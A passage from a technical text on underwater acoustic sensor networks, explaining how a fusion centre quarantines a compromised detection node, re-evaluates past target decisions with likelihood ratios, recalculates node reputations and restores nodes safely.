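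Quarantining one node does limited harm. If the nine-node network from the theory section loses one honest node and still requires five reports of a target, its detection probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94. If it instead requires reports from four of the remaining eight nodes, the detection probability is 0.99, but the false alarm probability rises from 0.0009 to 0.005.

Past decisions also need review. Suppose four of the nine nodes reported a target one night, the suspect node reported none, and the majority rule gave "no target". Together, the nine reports favoured a target by only 2.2 to 1. Without the suspect node's report, the ratio is 10 to 1. If investigators can show that the node reversed every report, its report counts as "target" and the ratio rises to 80 to 1. An analyst should then listen to the recordings from that night.

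The fusion centre should recompute its past decisions without the compromised node's votes, starting from the last time the node passed a check that an attacker could not have faked, because the tampering may have begun long before the alarm. In the sequential test, the running total's last low point before its final climb can be used to estimate when the node's behaviour changed. The fusion centre must also recalculate the other nodes' reputations, because they were based on decisions that the compromised node's votes affected. If the node's recordings went into the training data, developers should remove them and retrain the classifier.

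To restore a node, operators replace its software, keys and classifier with copies from before the compromise. Sending all this over an acoustic link could take many hours, so designers should store a clean copy of the software and classifier on the node, in memory that ordinary commands cannot change. If someone may have opened the node, the only safe option is to replace it. If the cause was a loudspeaker, reinstalling software will not help, and someone has to find the source. A restored node should start with a low weight, which should rise only after the node correctly reports several cooperating ships that it was not given advance notice of.
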